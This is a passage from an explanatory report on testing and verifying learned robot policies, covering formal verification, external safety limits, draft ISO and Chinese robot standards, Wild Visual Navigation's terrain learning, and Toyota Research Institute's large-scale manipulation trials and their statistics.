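Engineers could also try to prove that the policy itself is safe, which would reduce the need for an outside limit. Formal verification means proving mathematically that a system meets its specification in every case the model covers. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026) surveys attempts to verify learned robot policies this way.

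Reachability analysis calculates every state the robot could reach. Suppose a gripper slides along a rail towards a wall 1 m away, and a small network sets its speed every 0.1 seconds based on its position. The gripper starts somewhere between 0 and 0.10 m. A verification tool calculates the lowest and highest speeds the network can produce for any position in that range, say 0.2 and 0.5 m/s. After one step, the gripper must be between 0.02 and 0.15 m. The tool repeats the calculation from the new range. If no range reaches the wall before the task ends, the gripper can't hit the wall from any of those starting points, including ones nobody tested.

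The upper end of the new range corresponds to a gripper that starts at 0.10 m and moves at 0.5 m/s, even if the network always commands a slow speed from there. These overestimates accumulate, so the tool may report that a collision is possible when it could never happen. More precise methods reduce the problem but need more computation. Manganaris and colleagues found that most successes with this family of methods came from small simulated systems, such as quadrotors and simplified cars, and relied on accurate models of how the system moves.

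Hamilton-Jacobi reachability accounts for the worst possible disturbance at each moment, but the traditional version covers the robot's possible states with a grid. An arm with seven joints has seven angles and seven speeds, so 100 grid values for each makes 10²⁸ points. Researchers can train a network to approximate the answer, but then they have to trust the approximation.

Barrier functions can also certify that a policy is safe. Engineers find a function that marks out a safe region, then prove that the robot never leaves that region while following the policy. Researchers often train a neural network to act as this function. Training checks the network only at sampled points, so a solver must then check the whole region to rule out failures between them.

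Many tools assume a fairly small network with simple activation functions. According to the survey, published in January 2026, these tools often still could not analyze the transformers and diffusion models behind the leading robot policies, although work on them had begun. Two weaker methods scale better. Falsification searches for a case in which the policy breaks its specification, but failing to find one does not prove that none exists. Runtime monitors check for problems while the robot works, and researchers have used them on real one-armed and two-armed robots.

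Even with better verification tools, someone would still have to write the specification, which is the harder problem. "The gripper stays at least 10 cm from the wall" is easy to state mathematically, but for a policy that sees only camera pixels, "the mug is the right way up" requires a precise account of which images show an upright mug. The network in the MIT mug trials failed at this step. For now, engineers can prove more about a small filter that uses a known model of an arm than about the large policy whose commands the filter checks. This favours putting limits outside the policy, at least for hazards that engineers can define by position, speed or force.

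### How far outside limits can stretch

Recent papers on general-purpose robots largely agree that collision and force limits are necessary but not enough, but they differ on how well safeguards outside the learned policy can address the remaining risks.

Kim and colleagues want to extend the safeguard to cover meaning and human expectations as well as motion. They propose a decision gate, which reviews the robot's plan before it starts, and an action gate, which checks every motor command. No command may bypass these gates, and the safeguard should share no parameters or training objectives with the model it checks. They argue that good behaviour learned in training can't replace the safeguard, because if that behaviour fails in an unfamiliar situation, nothing else stops the model's commands from reaching the motors. Robot datasets also contain few catastrophic failures to learn from.

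The main example shows the two gates working together. When a child walks towards the path of a robot carrying a hot pan, the safeguard increases the clearance that the action gate enforces around the child from 0.3 m, the distance used to avoid a collision, to 1.0 m. The robot slows down and takes the pan to a spot further away. A fixed rule against hot objects near children would instead freeze the robot in place, still holding the pan. This is a worked scenario, not an experiment, but it offers a plausible way to turn a judgement about meaning into a distance.

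Sinha, Dixit and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots*, give outside safeguards a smaller role, calling them "a final, complementary layer". They think safety has to come from every stage of development, including data selection, training and hardware. Nobody can list all the physical states in which a robot serves peanuts to someone with an allergy, gives a one-year-old an uncut blueberry or leaves a blanket on a heater, which makes it hard to apply the convenient definition of physical safety as avoiding a set of dangerous states. The harm may also come long after the robot has acted and moved on. A safeguard for a general-purpose robot may need almost as much understanding as the robot itself.

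*Initiation Safety* (2026) adds an even earlier decision, whether a robot should approach or speak to someone at all. Engineers can set collision and force limits once for a fixed-task robot, but a general-purpose robot also has to make this decision, and the right answer varies between people and places.

Kim and colleagues accept much of the difficulty. If the safeguard is itself a large model, it may have learned from the same data as the policy and make the same mistakes. Suppose the policy produces a dangerous plan once in 100 tasks and the safeguard misses 5% of dangerous plans. If their errors are unrelated, a dangerous plan gets through once in 2,000 tasks. If the safeguard instead misses half of the dangerous plans this policy produces, one gets through every 200 tasks. Large models can also be slow. During a one-second check, a person at walking pace covers 1.6 m, more than the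 separation distance in the earlier example.

A safeguard can be worth having even if it is less capable than the policy, and it can be easier to test. A tester can show a knife detector thousands of images without moving a robot. If it finds the knife in 299 images in a row, the tester can be 95% confident that it misses fewer than 1% of knives in images like those. Getting similar evidence from real handovers would be slow and dangerous.

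Physical trials suggest that choosing the right limit is harder than enforcing it. Tsai and colleagues describe 30 trials of CORE, a system that works out safety rules from camera images and keeps a four-legged robot inside the resulting boundaries. The remaining failures happened because CORE misinterpreted the scene or put the boundary in the wrong place, not because the robot crossed a correct one. The sample is small, but the result fits the example of the knife. Tsai and colleagues also imagine a robot moving a lamp whose cord has caught on a glass pitcher, where the arm could stay a safe distance from the pitcher and still drag it off the table.

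The claim that a learned policy needs no separate safety validation is convincing for an arm in a cell with known tools and parts. It gets weaker as the robot handles more kinds of objects and as stopping becomes less safe. For a household robot, limits outside the policy can remove some hazards, such as fast collisions, from what the policy has to get right. Sinha and colleagues expect the rest of the safety case to depend heavily on evaluation that combines large offline tests with a limited number of real ones and counts failures by severity.

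### Standards for robots that walk and serve

According to the proposal for a new standard, published by BSI, the British standards body, ISO 10218 doesn't cover the hazards of a robot that moves around, and ISO 13482, the standard for service robots, doesn't cover industrial settings. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025), a review of 121 studies, likewise found that the main safety standards lag behind the technology.

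ISO 25785-1 is meant to fill the gap in standards for legged or wheeled robots that have to balance actively and could topple without power. ISO's page for the standard, *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots*, still listed it as a committee draft under consultation in June 2026, although some articles describe it as published. A draft at that stage normally needs further rounds of comment and voting.

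| Standard | What it covers | Status |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 10218, Parts 1 and 2 | Industrial robots and their cells | Revision published in 2025 |
| ISO 25785-1 | Self-balancing mobile robots in industry | Committee draft in June 2026 |
| ISO 26058-1 | Other industrial mobile robots | Working draft |
| ISO 13482, second edition | Service robots in homes and businesses | Final draft awaiting approval in June 2026 |
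| ISO 25874 | Requirements common to industrial and service robots | Working draft |
| China's six national standards | Humanoid robots | Published; in force from 1 April 2027 |

The draft of ISO 25785-1 excludes robots whose speed and direction of travel are solely under an operator's control. A humanoid steered around a warehouse by remote control would therefore be outside the standard. If a software update later let it choose its own route, it would fall within the standard without any change to its body. Only control of travel matters, so a humanoid that an operator steers from shelf to shelf would be outside the scope even if a learned policy controlled its arms.

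This affects many of the robots now on sale. LiveNews.co.nz's *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%* (2026), a release from the International Federation of Robotics, puts sales of full-size humanoids at about 7,000 in 2025 and notes that most current applications are specialised and often need teleoperation. A humanoid that loses power falls just as hard with an operator as without one, though having someone watch where it goes is a reason to treat an operated machine differently. A buyer should check which control modes a maker's safety claim covers, and check again after an update. The European Union's rules address the related question of robots that keep learning, which they call self-evolving behaviour.

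The draft also applies only to workplaces that exclude the public or restrict its access. ISO 13482 is the relevant standard in shops and homes. Its new edition sets requirements for physical contact between people and robots and adds material on functional safety. The Institute for Standardization of Serbia records that the final draft entered the approval stage on 24 July 2025. ISO's page for *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots* still listed it at that stage eleven months later, so the 2014 edition remained current. Two other projects are at an earlier stage. ISO 26058-1, a working draft, covers industrial mobile robots that don't need to balance, and ISO 25874, *Robotics — Safety requirements*, would set rules common to service and industrial robots.

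China has moved faster on standards for humanoids, which cover performance as well as safety. Its first six national standards consist of a general part, separate parts on perception, decision-making, movement and handling, and a specification for a shared simulation test platform. Beijing Daily (北京日报, 2026) reports several of the thresholds in *从“各说各话”到“同尺可比”*. A robot must grasp rigid objects with one arm at least 90% of the time, and soft or fragile objects at least 85% of the time. It must walk at 1 m/s or more on flat ground without a load. The advised maximum speed near people is 0.5 m/s. E Lei, whose centre led the drafting of the part on movement, describes the figures as a minimum standard.

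The newspaper doesn't say how many trials the grasping rates require, which makes the thresholds hard to interpret. A robot with a true success rate of 80% has a 38% chance of scoring 90% or better in ten attempts, but only a 0.6% chance in 100. Under the kind of rule NIST uses, a robot would need 16 successes in a row to show 90% reliability with 80% confidence.

In August 2026 China's industry ministry published a draft plan for at least 100 key humanoid standards by 2028, including methods for testing and grading what the robots can do, according to Xinhua's *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots* (2026). A grasping threshold can help a buyer compare robots, but it isn't a safety limit. A robot that only just meets the 90% rate would fail about 100 times in 1,000 grasps, and whether those failures are dangerous depends on what it drops and who is nearby.

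## A walking robot that learns terrain from its own steps

Limits on speed and force do little to protect a robot walking through a wood, where the ground may not hold its weight. A height map is not enough either, because tall grass that the robot could push through looks like a solid obstacle, and a bog can look as flat as firm ground. With Wild Visual Navigation, a system from ETH Zurich, the University of Oxford and the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, the robot learns which ground it can cross while a person drives it around for a few minutes.

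Frey, Mattamala and colleagues (2023) introduced the system in *Fast Traversability Estimation for Wild Visual Navigation*, using a four-legged robot called ANYmal C. Mattamala, Frey and colleagues (2024) extended it to several cameras in *Wild Visual Navigation*. In the field, the robot learns only to judge terrain. A controller trained beforehand moves the legs, and an ordinary planner chooses the route.

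### How the robot labels its own images

The system starts with DINO-ViT, a vision network already trained on unlabelled images. It turns each camera image into numerical features that tend to be similar for similar-looking things. The original version of the system then divides the image into about 100 segments by colour and averages the features within each one.

The labels come from how well the robot keeps to its commanded speed. If the operator asks for velocity (v̄ₓ, v̄ᵧ) and the robot achieves (vₓ, vᵧ), the error is

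E = ½[(v̄ₓ − vₓ)² + (v̄ᵧ − vᵧ)²]

After smoothing E, the system converts it to a traversability score between 0 (impassable) and 1 (easy):

τ = 1 / (1 + exp(k(E − E₀)))

Engineers set k and E₀ for each type of robot. For example, with k = 40 and E₀ = 0.1, if a robot is told to walk at 1.0 m/s and walks at 0.9 m/s, it gives the ground a score of 0.98. If it walks at only 0.4 m/s, the score is 0.04.

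The robot scores a patch of grass only after stepping onto it. To make the score useful for planning, the system projects the robot's track back into images taken earlier, when the patch was still ahead, and labels the image segments under the track with that score. Nava and colleagues' wheeled robot used its proximity sensors in much the same way.

A small network with random initial parameters then learns to predict the score from the features. It trains while the robot walks, using eight stored images in each training step. In the 2024 version, the part of the system that maps the terrain loads the new parameters every five seconds.

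Most of each image shows ground the robot never touched. The system provisionally labels all of it 0, but gives less weight to that label where the ground looks familiar. To measure familiarity, the network also learns to compress and reconstruct the features of ground it has walked on. It reconstructs similar ground well and things like trees and sky badly. If r is the reconstruction error for a segment, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of that error on walked ground, the confidence c is 1 when r is at most μ, and otherwise

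c = exp(−(r − μ)² / (2κ²σ²))

where κ is a setting, normally 2. Training minimises the following loss, in which f is the predicted score:

Σ over walked segments (f − τ)² + Σ over other segments (1 − c) · f²

Suppose the network gives a score of 0.8 to both an untouched stretch of lawn with c = 0.95 and a tree with c = 0.02. The lawn adds 0.03 to the loss, while the tree adds 0.63. Training therefore pushes the tree's score towards 0 and changes the lawn's score much less.

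### Two minutes of training

In an Oxford park, the map was very poor after 21 seconds. After about two minutes and 800 training steps, it showed dirt as passable and a tree as impassable. In a woodland, an operator drove the robot for two minutes and then gave it eight goals, all chosen to be behind trees. The robot reached all eight. Under the kind of calculation NIST uses, eight successes in eight attempts demonstrate 80% reliability with about 83% confidence, but only for that woodland and that demonstration.

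In a longer test, Frey and colleagues trained the robot on a park footpath for less than two minutes and then switched learning off. It followed the path in runs of 0.55, 0.5 and 1.4 km, with people correcting its heading at some junctions. The team had loosened two settings for the 0.5 km run, and someone had to intervene when the robot headed for muddy patches that looked like the path.

Mattamala and colleagues later drove a newer ANYmal from a laboratory to a grassy area in seven minutes. The learned map marked windows and closed glass doors as impassable, while a height-based map showed them as open. The robot learned this without walking into a door, probably because the glass looked unlike the floor it had crossed.

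### Other robots and other labels

How well a robot keeps to its commanded speed is a crude measure of how good the ground is. Hindel, Bultmann and colleagues (2026) found in *Self-Supervised Online Robot-Agnostic Traversability Estimation for Open-World Environments* that Wild Visual Navigation rated sand much like cobblestone, although sand takes more effort to cross. Their system, COTRATE, labels terrain by combining motor, motion and other internal readings and comparing them with readings from five minutes of travel on smooth ground. At one site, using the speed-based label instead nearly doubled the estimated effort of the routes planned for Boston Dynamics' Spot.

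The right label also depends on the robot's body. In one forest, a wheeled Husky easily drove over low branches, but Spot's legs got stuck.

Off-road vehicles can use a rougher ride as the warning. In *SALON*, Sivaprakasam, Triest and colleagues (2024) computed roughness from accelerometer and suspension readings on an all-terrain vehicle. After a few seconds on grass, the system could distinguish smooth vegetation from rough. With SALON at its more cautious setting, the safety driver intervened three times over five laps, compared with 23 times for a method based on the shape of the ground. An earlier learned system, trained in advance on far more data, needed four interventions but was faster, averaging 4.8 m/s compared with SALON's 3.6 m/s.

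### Testing a model that doesn't exist yet

Before the demonstration, a tester can examine the feature network, the training code and the settings, but the terrain model doesn't exist yet. The operator's route helps determine what that model learns. A robot steered only over gravel may stay on paths, while one also steered across grass may cut across lawns. The operator's skill affects the score in NIST's tests, but here the operator's choices continue to affect the robot's behavior after the operator has left.

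After the walk, the tester could hold back part of the log and check the model's predictions against the robot's own labels. Frey and colleagues did this at three sites and also had people label 209 images based on an expert operator's judgement of which ground was safe. The table compares a simple version, which treats all unwalked ground as impassable, with one that adds the confidence weighting.

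| Site | Simple version: robot's labels | Simple version: expert's labels | Weighted version: robot's labels | Weighted version: expert's labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hillside | 87.5% | 65.5% | 84.8% | 74.0% |
| Forest | 90.2% | 74.7% | 88.1% | 76.3% |
| Grassland | 87.8% | 63.6% | 86.7% | 69.0% |

At every site, the weighting improved agreement with the expert and reduced agreement with the robot's labels. A developer who relied on the held-back robot labels would have chosen the worse version. The full system, which also adjusts its cut-off between passable and impassable ground, agreed with the expert on 78% to 82% of the image area.

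Expert labels also aren't enough to determine which model will drive best. In *FLINT*, Bonilla, Boisvert and colleagues (2026) compared a model trained on human labels with three self-supervised models trained on labels from recorded drives. The human-labelled model scored highest on a standard set of images. But when each model drove a Husky for about 1.1 km along the same route, the human-labelled model needed seven interventions and the best self-supervised model needed three. If both had the same underlying intervention rate, a split at least this favourable to the self-supervised model would still happen about 17% of the time. The trial also covered only one route on one day, so it casts doubt on the image ranking but doesn't establish the reverse.

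### How a model with 98% accuracy can walk into a pond

The simple version's mistakes were mostly rejections of ground the robot could have crossed. Accepting ground the robot can't cross is more dangerous, but the log contains little evidence about that mistake because a competent operator avoids such ground.

Suppose a park has lawns, gravel paths, trees and a pond covered in duckweed, a floating plant that looks like grass from a distance. The operator knows about the pond and stays well away, so no image shows it. A tester hand-labels 1,000 patches from held-back images, of which 700 show lawn or gravel and 300 show trees, hedges or benches. The model classifies 690 of the first group and 290 of the second correctly, for an accuracy of 98%.

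The robot then receives a goal on the far side of the pond. The duckweed has nearly the same features as the lawn, so the model scores it 0.9 and the planner sends the robot straight across. The 98% accuracy was correct for the terrain in the test, which included no pond. Even if ten of the 1,000 patches had shown the pond and the model had got them all wrong, its accuracy could still have been 98%.

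Seeing the pond during training might not help much. Suppose the training images contain equal numbers of walked lawn patches, labelled 1, and unwalked pond patches, labelled 0, and the features can't tell them apart. The model must give both the same score, f. If the confidence is 0.9, the pond's label gets a weight of only 0.1, so training minimises

(f − 1)² + 0.1f²

The confidence weighting raises f from 0.5 to 1/1.1 ≈ 0.91. It made the system less cautious on lawns, but it also discards most of the evidence about the pond. *TACOS* (2026), a paper on choosing footsteps from camera images, warns that ground that looks similar may not give similar physical support.

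Neighbouring video frames are nearly identical, so if the tester splits the log so that one goes into training and the next into the test, the score will be too high. Bonilla and colleagues avoided this by keeping each recorded drive entirely in one set. That makes the 98% more trustworthy for lawn and gravel, but the test still won't cover the pond if the operator avoided it on every drive.

### Looking for the missing hazards

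An anomaly score, such as the confidence score in Wild Visual Navigation, can make a robot avoid ground unlike anything it has crossed. This works for hazards that look strange, but not for the pond, which looks familiar. It can also keep the robot off safe ground. Sivaprakasam and colleagues object that Wild Visual Navigation needs someone to drive the robot on every type of terrain it should visit.

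Relaxing the score makes the robot more likely to cross unfamiliar terrain, whether or not it is safe. If a segment's reconstruction error is four standard deviations above the mean, its confidence is 0.14 with κ = 2 but 0.41 with κ = 3. The researchers had made this change before the run that ended in mud, and had also raised the permitted false-positive rate from 15% to 30%. The system calculates that rate by treating unfamiliar segments as the impassable ones, so mud that looks like the path would not count as a false positive.

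SALON adds a little human knowledge by having a person click on one tree in an earlier image. The system then permanently treats similar features as dangerous. This covers a common hazard that the vehicle can't safely learn about by driving into it, but someone has to think of the hazard first. The system also rejects anything very different from every type of terrain in its reference images.

The operator's detours can also provide evidence about terrain. *TravSUITE* (Triest, Shaban and colleagues, 2026) trained a system for fast off-road driving on the assumption that expert drivers choose locally good routes. For each 50 m stretch, a planner finds the best route on the current cost map. Training then raises the cost of ground that the planner chose but the driver avoided, and lowers it where the driver went. In field trials, combining better map completion with risk estimates cut navigation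 errors by as much as 80%. However, the system can learn about a pond this way only if the operator detours around it and the planner would have crossed it.

A tester can instead collect pictures of hazards deliberately. The robot can photograph a pond without entering it, and people can label the pictures. Because the feature network stays fixed, the tester could store the features of these images and check each newly trained model against them in the field, before the robot sets off. As with the knife detector, a long run of correct answers would be good evidence only if the pictures show many different ponds.

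Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *SyNeT*, used an image generator to add hazards such as rocks, logs and tree stumps to real scenes. Adding them to 20% of the training images reduced the rate at which one model marked impassable areas as passable from 13.3% to 9.7% on altered test images and from 9.7% to 8.3% on unaltered ones. The improvement on unaltered images shows that the model had learned more than how to spot edits.

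In another experiment, training worked slightly better with a set that included many badly drawn objects than with one containing only good ones. Training data therefore takes less work to produce, but a test with artificial objects may still be easier than one with real hazards. Adding a log is simpler than creating a realistic patch of ground that looks firm but isn't. A hazard set also has to suit the particular robot, since the forest that trapped Spot didn't trap Husky. Developers who train on one set will need a different one for testing.

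### Testing the learning procedure

Since each site produces a new model, a developer can test the procedure that produces it. In each trial, the developer takes the robot to a new site, has an operator follow the written instructions, trains a fresh model and sees how the robot performs. The sample size is the number of sites, not the number of images or goals. The eight woodland goals all tested the same model, so they count as one trial of the procedure. Ten sites without a failure would meet NIST's target of 80% reliability with 80% confidence, if the sites fairly represented the places where people will use the robot.

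When Frey and colleagues trained the system separately at each of three sites, its agreement with the expert was 81%, 82% and 78%. When they tested a model from one site at another, agreement ranged from 73% to 82% and averaged about 78%. Retraining therefore gained about three percentage points on average, although the hillside model did better on grassland than the model trained there. The sites were within a few kilometres of each other and the recordings came from the same day, so the researchers expected larger drops with a change of season or a move from town to countryside.

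Results from a different robot can be much worse. Bonilla and colleagues replayed 24 recorded Husky drives through their own version of Wild Visual Navigation and ranked the cost of the route the robot actually took against 100 random alternatives. The average rank was 54, where 0 is the best possible result and 50 is chance. This doesn't show how the original system would perform on ANYmal, but it is a good reason to repeat the tests when the robot changes. The ranking also measures agreement with the driver's route, so it too misses hazards that every driver avoids.

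Developers should report results for each site separately, because an average can hide sites where the procedure always fails. If it succeeds in every attempt at 18 sites and fails in every attempt at the other two, its average success rate across sites is 90%, but the robot is useless to an owner whose land resembles those two. Developers should also use several operators, since a cautious operator and a bold one will produce different models.

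They can also leave one type of terrain out of the demonstration and see how the robot responds to it. With COTRATE's recordings, for example, a tester could train Spot's model without the forest data and check whether it still sends the robot into one. This is closer to the case of the missing pond than an ordinary held-out test set is, but it works only for terrain that someone has thought to include in the trial.

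If a robot keeps learning after it sets off, a good result at the start may not last. In *Experience-Driven Continual Learning of Terrain Traversability for Quadruped Robots*, Bricarello, Soares and colleagues (2026) added a check before each update. The new model had to predict recent footsteps better than the current one, without getting more than 0.15% worse on a fixed set of older footsteps. The check accepted 53 of 80 proposed updates. It rejected 24 for doing too badly on the older set and three for not improving on recent footsteps. The loss of accuracy on the older set was 23% smaller than with a version that checked only recent footsteps, and the improvement on new terrain was almost the same. The comparison used one recorded sequence of artificial grass and two kinds of foam.

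The check compares each update only with the model it would replace, so small losses can add up. After 100 accepted updates, the error measure on the older set could be 16% higher than at the start. Comparing each update with the original model as well would prevent that. Both sets of footsteps come only from ground the robot has touched, so a pond it has never entered is missing from this check too, unless someone adds pictures of one.

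## Toyota Research Institute's trials of learned manipulation

Wild Visual Navigation trains a new model at every site, so no two tests measure quite the same thing. A frozen policy that controls a pair of arms at a table should be much easier to measure, because testers can set up the same scene repeatedly. Toyota Research Institute, a laboratory owned by the carmaker, tested such policies on an unusually large scale. *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (Barreiros, Beaulieu and colleagues, 2025) reports 1,800 rollouts on real robots and more than 47,000 in simulation.

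Researchers at the Toyota Research Institute wanted to know whether a robot that has already learned hundreds of tasks learns a new one better than a robot that starts from nothing. They call a policy trained on many tasks a large behaviour model. The model takes in camera images, the positions of the arms and a written instruction, then refines random numbers into a short sequence of movements. The robot carries out the first 0.8 seconds of the sequence before the model takes in new observations and predicts the next sequence.

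The institute trained policies by behaviour cloning, drawing on about 1,700 hours of demonstrations. It recorded roughly 545 of those hours itself, mostly by teleoperation, and took the rest from public datasets. The researchers then compared up to three policies on each task: a single-task policy trained only on demonstrations of that task, a pretrained model trained on the whole collection, and a copy of the pretrained model fine-tuned on that task.

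### Blind trials in random order

The hardware trials covered eight tasks. Three were short, such as turning a mug right side up or moving a kiwi fruit to the centre of the table. The other five had many steps, and the longest, coring and slicing an apple, could take three minutes. The 1,800 hardware rollouts cover 36 combinations of task, policy and condition, with 50 rollouts for each. The simulation trials had about 200 for each combination.

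Evaluators arranged the objects, ran every policy once in random order, then moved on to the next arrangement, so changes in light during the day affected all the policies about equally. To put the objects back in place, they matched the live camera picture to an image of the intended scene.

The evaluator didn't know which policy was running. This mattered because the evaluator also decided when to end a rollout, and someone who expected the new model to do well might have given it a little longer.

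The researchers also tested the policies under distribution shift. In hardware tests, they moved some tasks to a robot station that had provided no fine-tuning data for those tasks, or introduced unfamiliar objects and clutter. In simulation, they changed the lighting, textures and camera settings.

Each rollout of a long task got one score for whether the robot succeeded and another for the share of milestones it reached. The apple task has 14 milestones, including coring the apple, cutting it in half and putting the knife back in its sheath. A policy that sliced the apple but dropped the sheath would fail the task but still get a high milestone score, while one that never picked up the apple would score zero on both.

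A separate group rechecked about 27% of the real rollouts and disagreed with 2.3% of the success scores. An error that small hardly affects a comparison between success rates of 50% and 80%, but it would be a serious problem when measuring a failure that happens once in a thousand rollouts.

### Main results

Across tasks, the fine-tuned models beat the single-task policies both in normal conditions and under distribution shift, and their advantage was larger under shift. In simulation, the fine-tuned model was clearly better on 3 of 16 familiar tasks in normal conditions and on 10 of 16 in shifted ones.

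Barreiros and colleagues estimate that, overall, fine-tuned models also need three to five times less task data than single-task policies to perform equally well. When setting a breakfast table, a model fine-tuned on 15% of the task's 229 demonstrations completed more of the task than a single-task policy trained on all of them. The single-task policy never finished the task in 50 attempts.

Without fine-tuning, the pretrained large model performed about as well as the single-task policies in simulation and worse than them on hardware under normal conditions. It often did the wrong task, such as picking up a different object from the one named in the instruction.

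### How many rollouts separate two policies

Suppose a policy succeeds in 25 of 50 rollouts. To work out what its long-run success rate, p, might be, Barreiros and colleagues begin by treating every value from 0 to 1 as equally likely. After s successes in n rollouts, the probability density at each value is proportional to

pˢ · (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ˢ

For 25 successes in 50 rollouts, the middle 95% of this distribution runs from about 37% to 63%. For 100 in 200, it runs from 43% to 57%. Halving the uncertainty takes about four times as many rollouts.

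Comparing two policies is harder because both rates are uncertain. If their true success rates are p₁ and p₂, the number of rollouts each policy needs is roughly

n = 7.85 · [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

This gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference, with a 5% risk of reporting one when the policies are equally good.

| True success rates | Rollouts needed for each policy |
|---|---|
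| 50% and 80% | 36 |
| 50% and 70% | 91 |
| 50% and 60% | 385 |
| 50% and 55% | 1,562 |

With 50 rollouts per policy, a tester will usually detect a difference of about 26 percentage points, but will miss an improvement from 50% to 60% about five times in six. Barreiros and colleagues warn that many robotics papers may be measuring noise. Smaller experiments illustrate the problem. In *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations*, Cowling (2026) ran 1,340 scored attempts at putting a ball in a basket with a low-cost arm. When he tested the same frozen policy twice, in blocks of ten attempts, the two results differed by two successes on average. If each attempt were a coin toss, chance alone would produce an average difference of about 1.8.

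Many papers don't give readers enough information to judge this. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (Abuelsamen, 2026) surveyed 113 learning methods for robot hands and found only 70 for which the number of trials used to calculate a success rate was stated. The definition of success also varied. One paper required the hand to hold an object 10 cm above the table for 20 seconds, while another accepted half a second in simulation.

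Even the Toyota intervals don't account for chance in training, which can make the same data and code produce a better or worse policy the next time. Suppose half of training runs produce a policy that succeeds 70% of the time and the other half produce one that succeeds 50% of the time. Thousands of rollouts with one policy would measure its success rate precisely but would not measure the other's. Barreiros and colleagues acknowledge that their intervals apply only to the policies they tested. A manufacturer that retrains its policy every month would have to test each version, or train several copies and measure how much their performance varies.

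Comparing policies on many tasks also raises the chance of finding a false difference. The researchers limited that risk to 5% on each task but didn't correct for the number of tasks. If two policies were equally good on 16 tasks and the results were independent, the chance of at least one false difference could be as high as 56%. Chance couldn't plausibly explain ten differences in the same direction, but it could explain the single task, stacking plates under shifted conditions, on which the fine-tuned model did worse and the researchers found no particular cause.

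### Stopping a comparison early

A tester who planned 50 rollouts might want to stop after 15 if one policy was far ahead. This is risky with an ordinary statistical test, because checking after every rollout gives a worse policy many chances to look better by luck. NIST's rule for response robots has a milder form of the same problem, because it has only three possible stopping points.

Sequential tests allow for repeated checking. Snyder, Badithela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Success*, describe one that keeps a running score, X, starting at 1. After each pair of rollouts, the tester multiplies the score by

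1 + ξ · (r₁ − r₀)

where r₁ is the new policy's result, r₀ is the old policy's result, and ξ is a number between 0 and 1 chosen before the pair begins. The tester declares the new policy better if X reaches 20. If the new policy is really no better, X doesn't grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. That gives 95% confidence however often the tester looks.

For example, if ξ stays at 0.5, a pair in which only the new policy succeeds multiplies X by 1.5, a pair in which only the old policy succeeds halves it, and a tie leaves it unchanged. Eight wins without a loss bring X to 25.6, so the test can stop. With one loss, the test needs ten wins. The actual method adjusts ξ as results come in, which usually makes it faster.

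Partial scores provide more information than success-or-failure results. If both policies fail to slice the apple, those results give no evidence about which is better, but partial scores do if one policy completed 12 of the 14 milestones and the other completed 3.

Snyder and colleagues applied sequential tests to the Toyota results for the long tasks, comparing fine-tuned models with single-task policies.

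| Trials | Original number of rollouts | Best test using success or failure | Snyder and colleagues' test using partial scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real robots, five tasks | 500 | 376 | 286 |
| Simulation, five tasks | 2,000 | 1,280 | 598 |

The reduction in rollouts varied greatly between tasks. Using partial scores, the test distinguished the policies after 12 rollouts of each for setting the breakfast table and 29 for slicing the apple. It did not distinguish them for fitting a rotor to a bicycle wheel, even after all 50.

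Stopping early settles which policy is better but leaves its success rate uncertain. A policy that succeeded in 6 of 12 rollouts could have a long-run success rate anywhere from about 25% to 75%. A developer choosing between two training methods can work with the comparison alone, but someone deciding whether to put the robot in a kitchen needs to know the rate itself and any failures too rare to show up in 12 rollouts.

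### The robot that didn't move

One simulated task was to turn a cup upside down. The single-task policy succeeded 68.5% of the time, and the fine-tuned model 33.5%. In 89 of the fine-tuned model's 200 rollouts, the robot stayed in its starting pose until time ran out. When it moved, it succeeded about 60% of the time.

Barreiros and colleagues traced the problem to the recordings. Some demonstrations began with the arms still for a few moments, because the operator was slow to start or the teleoperation display loaded after recording had begun. The policy had learned to copy this pause. While it waited, the camera image stayed the same, so there was little in its input to prompt a different action at the next step.

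To stop the robot from waiting before it moved, the researchers cut the start of each recording, up to the point where the gripper had moved 5 cm or turned 15 degrees. When they did this to the pretraining data, the robot started promptly, but the pretrained model did the wrong task more often. They suspect the model had learned from the still frames to rely on the instruction, because the opening image looked the same for several tasks. For the main simulation trials, they therefore removed the still frames only from the fine-tuning and single-task training data, which left some of the waiting behaviour in the fine-tuned model.

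A tester who tried only harder conditions would have missed this failure, because the robot did not freeze in this way on the cup task when the researchers changed the lighting, textures and cameras. It didn't freeze on real hardware either, where still frames made up a much smaller share of the data. But the same fault can occur on a real arm. Cowling found that one type of policy hardly ever started moving until he trimmed a still period, typically 2.8 seconds, from the beginning of his demonstrations. Another type failed to start in 47% of attempts.

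The fault came from how the institute recorded the demonstrations, so engineers could not have found its cause by reading the robot's code, as they would with a scripted robot. Anyone validating a cloned policy therefore has a reason to inspect the demonstrations as well as the robot's behaviour. In this case, a simple check of how long the arms stay still at the start of each demonstration would have revealed the problem before training.

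### An error found after the evaluation

The second fault came from the way the training code scaled numbers. Different robots make movements of different sizes, so the code converts each movement, x, to a common scale using the 2nd and 98th percentiles of the dataset it came from, x₂ and x₉₈:

y = 2(x − x₂) / (x₉₈ − x₂) − 1

During pretraining, a coding error scaled some examples from one dataset by the range of another, so the model received wrong numbers for some movements. For example, if nearly all the movements in one dataset are between −2 and 2 cm, and those in another are between −10 and 10 cm, a 1 cm movement becomes 0.5 on the first dataset's scale but only 0.1 on the second's.

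The researchers found the error after finishing the evaluation. Repeating the hardware trials would have cost too much, so they trained a corrected model and tested it in simulation. Under normal conditions, the correction made little difference. Under distribution shift, the corrected pretrained model beat the original overall and on 4 of the 16 individual tasks.

Thousands of rollouts had not revealed the mistake, because a success rate doesn't show how well the policy could have done with correct training. A tester who sees 60% can't tell that it should have been 70%. Ordinary software checks could have caught the error with much less effort, for instance by converting a known movement to the common scale and back.

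The main comparison is still valid despite the error. The error affected the large models but not the single-task policies, so it probably made the large models look worse than they should have. The hardware results remain valid for the policies that produced them, but they don't carry over to the corrected model, even though the change was an improvement.

### Bounds on rare harm

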